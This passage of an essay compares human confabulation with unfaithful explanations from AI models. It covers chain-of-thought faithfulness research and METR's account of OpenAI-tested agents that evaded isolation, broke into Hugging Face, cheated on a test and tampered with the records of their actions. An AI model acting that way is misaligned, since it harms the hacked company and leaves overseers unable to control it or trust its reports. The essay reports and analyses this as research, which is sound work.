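The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without anyone who had done this. Participants found it harder to say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

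Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Other people looked at all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. So these participants passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, against outsiders who knew far more than those who had guessed about the job applicant.

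Morris and colleagues admit that the participants may not have been introspecting. Someone might already know that she hates small homes, and infer that size mattered to her. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. But if we only want to know why she chose a particular home, whether she is right about her reason matters more than how she knows it.

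The choices were also unusually easy to explain. The researchers set out all the attributes in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. Marta's situation was very different when she raised her hand at the auction. The researchers also had a whole series of choices to work from rather than a single bid, as in the gambling experiment that Hempel described.

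A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports a much less encouraging result about food. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and also ranked those attributes. Only 12.9% put first the attribute that seemed to have mattered most in their choices, hardly better than the 11% expected from random rankings. However, 27 choices may be too few to estimate nine weights. Morris and colleagues used a hundred because their simulations showed that accurate estimates required a large number. Some participants' rankings may therefore have reflected what mattered to them more accurately than Farber's estimates did.

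### When to believe the agent

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. They add that their own predictions were no better, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Their studies therefore can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, and neither can Morris and colleagues' study, which used orderly tables of homes. The experiments do establish that someone can sincerely give a plausible reason that was not her reason.

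Psychologists still disagree about how much people are influenced without knowing it. In *The Primacy of Conscious DM*, their reply to commentators, Newell and Shanks argue that theories of decision-making have exaggerated unconscious influences, and that tests of awareness must be "reliable, relevant, immediate, and sensitive". The stocking survey fails the relevance requirement if it asked about position when people were following a rule about order. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that many studies depend on imperfect measures of what people know about themselves. But they think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that people probably cannot report everything that affects them, given how the mind is organised.

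We can ask what makes an explanation more likely to be right, rather than how often explanations are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people will be accurate when the influence on them was easy to notice and a plausible cause, and when there were few other plausible causes. The case of the driver who swerved round the child meets these conditions, so we can be confident that he swerved because of her, but less confident that the empty lane influenced him.

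Marta is in a worse position. If the frame caught her eye, she will probably still say it was the sky, because dealers are supposed to buy pictures for their skies, not their frames. Tom has two plausible reasons for refusing the lift, so he could easily pick the wrong one. People can also fail to give a reason when they probably had a good one, like the fire officer who credited a sixth sense for his decision to leave the burning house.

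### Reasons that become useful later

In "Rationalization is rational" (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that making up reasons for an act afterwards can be good for us. When people rationalise, they act, then construct beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopt them. Cushman points out that much of what we do comes from habits, instincts and social norms. These may contain useful information because experience, evolution or other people have shaped them, even though they don't work by calculating what would be best. Rationalising what they lead us to do can put some of this information into a form we can reason with.

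Suppose Nadia always walks round a field after rain instead of taking the path across it. She picked up the habit from her mother and has never thought about it. One wet morning a visitor asks why they are going the long way, and Nadia says the path is clay and must get slippery. This has only just occurred to her, but it is true, and it is why her mother started going round. A week later Nadia comes to another clay path in the rain, remembers what she said, and holds on to the fence.

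Her explanation has been useful, but it may not explain why she went round the field that morning. That depends on how the habit works, as it does when Pollard reaches for the hook where he keeps his keys. If she would have gone round even after hearing that the farmer had covered the path with gravel, the risk of slipping was not her reason. Cushman would agree. He calls rationalisation a "useful fiction" because it attributes reasoning to processes that involved none. Hempel could accept that the fiction is useful and still object to Dray, since he denied only that a fictitious calculation explains an act.

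But if hearing about the gravel would have led Nadia to cross the field, her explanation is correct, even though she thought of it only when the visitor asked.

A reason people give for a past answer can change their later opinions even if it wasn't why they gave that answer. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people for their political views and secretly reversed some of their answers. People corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further among those who had also had to give arguments for them. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

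One of these people might support a petrol tax, then see an altered form on which she seems to oppose it, and explain that the tax would be unfair to people in the countryside. If she opposes the tax a week later, that argument may be part of the reason. But it cannot explain her first answer, which was in favour of the tax.

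## Reasons given for what AI systems do

Researchers can observe more of what happens inside an AI system than Nisbett and Wilson could observe in the mind of a woman who picked the last pair of stockings. A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, through a huge number of calculations using values it has learned from existing text. Its developers can inspect all of those values, though nobody yet knows how to interpret most of them. So when a model gives a reason for an answer, researchers can sometimes compare that reason with what happened inside the program. They call a stated reason faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output.

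### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

When researchers traced the calculation, they found two parallel routes rather than this method, which is how children learn to add. One route estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, giving a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, which give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

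| | Method the model reported | Method the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Tens | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The sum is somewhere near 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both at once |

The model's report was partly right. The 5 did come from the 6 and the 9, but Lindsey and colleagues found no carried 1. They think the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

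The schoolbook method is enough to show that 95 is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. The difference could show up in the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes an answer ten too low, and only in sums that require carrying, whereas combining a rough total with a last digit could make it ten too high or too low in any sum. For example, 42 + 57 requires no carrying, but combining a rough total of 105 with the last digit 9 would give 109.

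Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false report to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain how they add usually mention carrying. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in a similar way, by drawing on shared beliefs about what causes what. It is unclear whether the model's answer is confabulation, because people who confabulate are sincere and a model may not be capable of sincerity.

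Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, checked the whole procedure of a small network that only adds, and found that it carries digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe another method in three medium-sized language models. These models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them using the "Clock" algorithm. On a dial with ten hours, for example, moving nine hours on from 6 brings the hand to 5. We therefore learn little about how a model adds from knowing that it adds correctly.

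### What tracing can establish

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a way to trace a model's calculation by building a second model that is easier to read and behaves approximately like the first. The second model contains "features", many of which respond to something people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the second model, it provides only hypotheses about the original. The researchers test a hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

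One such test involved the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature was also active when the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model gave 1998 instead. This is good evidence that they had identified the feature's role correctly, because they used their account of it to make a successful prediction in a quite different situation.

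However, Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those, they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier parts of the text to use. We can be fairly confident that a route exists if it appears in a trace and the tests support it, but a trace may miss other routes. The evidence that the model estimated the size of the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did not carry a digit.

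Tracing can also show that a reason a model gives after its answer did influence that answer. The researchers described a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", then added that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features connected with it were already active when the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

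In another example, a man was short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, and explained that such pain would raise the suspicion of a life-threatening heart condition. The researchers could not tell whether this danger had influenced the suggestion. A doctor given the two explanations could not know from reading them that the evidence for one was much better.

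### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hempel could not object that this calculation never took place, since anyone can read it. But it may not have determined the answer, just as Colonel Harding's hour of thought may not have determined her order.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents the two possibilities with a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer by way of the chain of thought:

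P → C → A.

In unfaithful reasoning, the model reaches its answer by a shortcut that bypasses the chain of thought. The chain of thought may still be sensible and agree with the answer, but it does not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation and cases where it did not. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64, as it said it had. It could not work out the cosine of 23423. In one attempt it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed. In another, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5 to get 4, but the trace indicates that it got the 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5.

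The 4 led to the 0.8, although anyone who reads that chain of thought will think it was the other way round. The researchers confirmed this by suggesting other answers, and the model's reasoning arrived at each of them. When they suggested other answers to the square root problem, the model always gave the correct answer.

Research on this problem goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and write a rationale that left the cue out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that were further trained to reason at length, comparing their answers to a question with and without a hint. If a model chooses B without the hint but D when the prompt mentions that a professor favours D, the hint presumably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention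 it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

This applies the counterfactual test to the hint. Researchers can run it on a single model, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of people. But a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single switch is weak evidence. The professor's opinion may also have led the model to a real point in favour of D. In that case, its reasoning would be incomplete but not false, like the explanation of a woman who chose the last pair of stockings because its position made the weave seem finer.

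*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, looks for unfaithful reasoning without using hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for one model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

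These rates are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who considered only answers that a hint had changed. Their result shows how often models conceal an influence when there is one, not how often this happens in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues used more ordinary questions, but their test misses any bias that does not depend on the order in which the things compared are named. Suppose a model always says that the more famous of two rivers is longer, and then supports its answer with figures. It will pass the test because it picks the same river whichever is named first, although the figures had nothing to do with its choice.

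Models trained to reason at length may be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such models did substantially better than models without this training. But that comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which invited the model to agree with the user.

### When a model needs its working

People can add 3 and 4 in their heads, but most need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. If someone gets the multiplication right only when they have paper, what they write must be helping them reach the answer. Language models are similar, since they can calculate only so much before producing the next piece of text, and they can use what they have already written.

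*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, tests whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and see what the model would answer at that point. Suppose the full reasoning has four sentences and ends in the answer C. If the model would also have answered C after each of the first three sentences, it had probably settled on C early. If it would have answered A until it wrote the third sentence, that sentence probably mattered.

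Reasoning that comes after the answer is settled may still be faithful, as the paper points out. The model may write down the point that settled it, as it seems to have done with pre-eclampsia. Reasoning that the model needs may also be unfaithful. The extra text might help by giving the model more time to compute, whatever the words mean, or it might carry information in a code that readers do not notice.

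A model may also have a second way of reaching its answer, as Tom had a second reason for refusing the lift. It would then give the same answer when someone cut its reasoning short, even if the reasoning had produced the answer the first time.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* avoids this by leaving the reasoning in place and putting mistakes into it. For example, if a model is adding up a bill, the researchers might change a subtotal from £30 to £40. If the final total is £10 too high, the model relied on the written subtotal. If the total is correct, the model either noticed the mistake or ignored the subtotal. The paper reports that models sometimes bypass their written reasoning. Its main conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that the difficulty of the task shapes the role reasoning plays.

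*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that a model's reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do well. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who describe "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. These findings are compatible, because a model may settle an easy question before writing anything and then write a page of argument that doesn't affect its answer, but it has to reason through a hard question before it can answer.

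We can therefore put more trust in a chain of thought when we know that the model could not have done the task without it. But we cannot learn this from the text alone, because reasoning that decided the answer can look just like reasoning that did not. The reader is in the same position as the historian whose calculation fits both Harding's order and Pike's.

### Changing the reason and running the model again

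*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a direct way to check a stated reason. Researchers take the factors that the model cited as decisive in its reasoning, change them in the prompt, and run the model again. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low. If it approves an otherwise identical application with a higher income, its explanation passes the test. If it rejects that one too, either income was not the reason or the model had another sufficient reason. The researchers can then change the applicant's age or address, and run every version a hundred times.

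*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. The objection matters more to Davidson, who would want to know what caused this particular refusal, than to Hempel, who is interested in how the model is disposed to act.

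In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly. They then removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They conclude that matching concepts are not a reliable sign that the reasoning is faithful, and that we have to test whether the concepts drive the answer. Similarly, a brain scan of the man on the train might have detected his knowledge that he had reached his own station, even though that was not why he got off.

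### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

Observers also give reasons for what AI systems do, especially when something goes wrong. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that could run programs and work on a task for days. OpenAI let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examine the agents' records.

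METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before the investigation, gives OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR instead thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

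METR describes the agents as believing and wanting things, and it would be hard to describe the incident in any other way. In those terms, a calculation that supports its view would be:

1. The agents want the scorer to pass them.
2. Many of them cannot solve their tasks in the way the instructions require.
3. They can get the right answer by cheating, but the scorer will read the record of what they did and fail them.
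4. Hugging Face may have information about how the scorer works.
5. So the thing to do is to break into Hugging Face.

Like Louis XIV's calculation, this one depends on a false belief. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any check on how the agents got their answers, so the agents could simply have cheated and submitted them.

Good evidence besides the attack itself supports that belief. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, and more than two days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They then put a great deal of effort into making it look as if they had got their answers legitimately, including by tampering with the records of their actions. Agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them, but they had a reason to learn about the scorer. This is the kind of positive evidence that Dray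 asks historians to find.

METR's other main source is what the agents wrote. Its researchers had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and tag every motive it found:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
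| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures give little reason to prefer either METR's explanation or OpenAI's, since most of the agents had both motives. METR's case depends more on the model's judgement of which motive came first. The model chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. But METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the scorer.

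METR warns that it did not have time to check the tags carefully. It also found that the model doing the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, makes clear in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the motives came from the agents' chains of thought, so even perfect tags would be misleading if those were unfaithful.

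The five-line calculation may also be too neat. METR says agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting to share. So an observer could still credit the agents with more of a plan than they had, even though, unlike the swerving driver, they had written down their reasoning.

What the agents wrote did not always affect what they did. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely stopped them. In one case where doubts did, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be inappropriate and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent objected that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent did not send the email. An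 investigator who searched the records for ethical considerations would have found both kinds of case, and could have told them apart only by looking at what the agents did next.

Researchers could run the counterfactual test by telling a new agent that the scorer looks only at the final answer, then seeing whether it still joined the attack. METR could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Even with the model, the test would have been difficult, because agents joined after reading messages from hundreds of other agents, and the researchers would have had to reproduce those messages.

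### Treating a machine as an agent

METR and OpenAI explain the attack by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance". We take this stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer says that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This is useful to know if you are playing against the program, though nothing in its code states that rule. Dennett thinks such a description can still be correct because it captures a real pattern in how the program behaves.

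His view supports the idea that a reconstructed calculation can describe a disposition, and it has the same limits. If we treat Claude 3.5 Haiku as an agent that wants to give correct answers, we will predict that it says 95 regardless of how it does the addition. To choose between two motives for the attack on Hugging Face, we would have to find situations where the two motives lead to different behaviour.

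Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends explaining a machine's decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, even when the explanation does not match how a network computes its output. He points out that people usually explain their own decisions this way, including official decisions with high stakes, and we do not expect a judge, for example, to describe what her neurons did. Zerilli argues that an explanation in these terms that tracks the system's behaviour will often be enough to tell us whether a decision is justified, though he accepts that we sometimes need a deeper explanation.

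His position is stronger than it may sound because it requires explanations to track behaviour. Suppose the loan model is influenced by where people live, but its explanations mention only income. Those explanations will fail to predict how it treats two applicants with the same income and different addresses. But an applicant sees only her own case. If she suspects discrimination, hearing that her income would have justified a rejection will not satisfy her, because she wants to know whether it was why the model rejected her.

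Other philosophers doubt that we should talk about a model's reasons at all. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff denies that current methods for explaining a model's classifications reveal its reasons for them. In a 2023 lecture, *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, Halina considered applying philosophers' accounts of mechanisms to AI instead. On a mechanistic approach, the explanation that the model carried the 1 is wrong about how the model works, even if it shows that 95 is the right answer.

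*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that people trust models too much because the models' written reasoning seems faithful. By its definition, an explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what caused the output and leaves out nothing critical. Human explanations often don't meet this standard. The driver who says that he swerved because of the child doesn't mention the years of practice that let him do it in time, and we don't think he is misleading us. But if a model recommends a drug partly because the prompt mentioned that the hospital's manager prefers it, an explanation that lists only the patient's symptoms leaves out what the patient would most want to know.

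Plausibility is also weaker evidence when the explanation comes from a model. We have good reason to believe Ruth when she tells us why she knocked over her glass, because people usually know what they are trying to do. A model that has learned to explain things by imitating people will produce explanations that sound like Ruth's, whether or not they are true of the model.

On the other hand, we can test a model in ways we could never test Ruth. We can give it the same prompt a thousand times, then change one word and do the same again. The model won't remember the earlier trials, whereas Tom would remember Greg's first offer of a lift if Greg repeated it. If we have access to the model's inner workings, we can also suppress a single feature and see what happens.

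When we ask why Tom refused, we assume that he acts for reasons. Whether a language model does is disputed, and more tests may not settle it. Suppose we find from tests that the loan model rejected an application because of the applicant's income, in the sense that it would have approved the application if her income had been higher and nothing else made a difference. Dennett could say that low income was the model's reason, just as it might be a bank clerk's. Someone who shares Graff's doubts could accept every result and reply that we have found what the model's output depends on, not its reason. The applicant can find out whether her address counted against her without settling this dispute.
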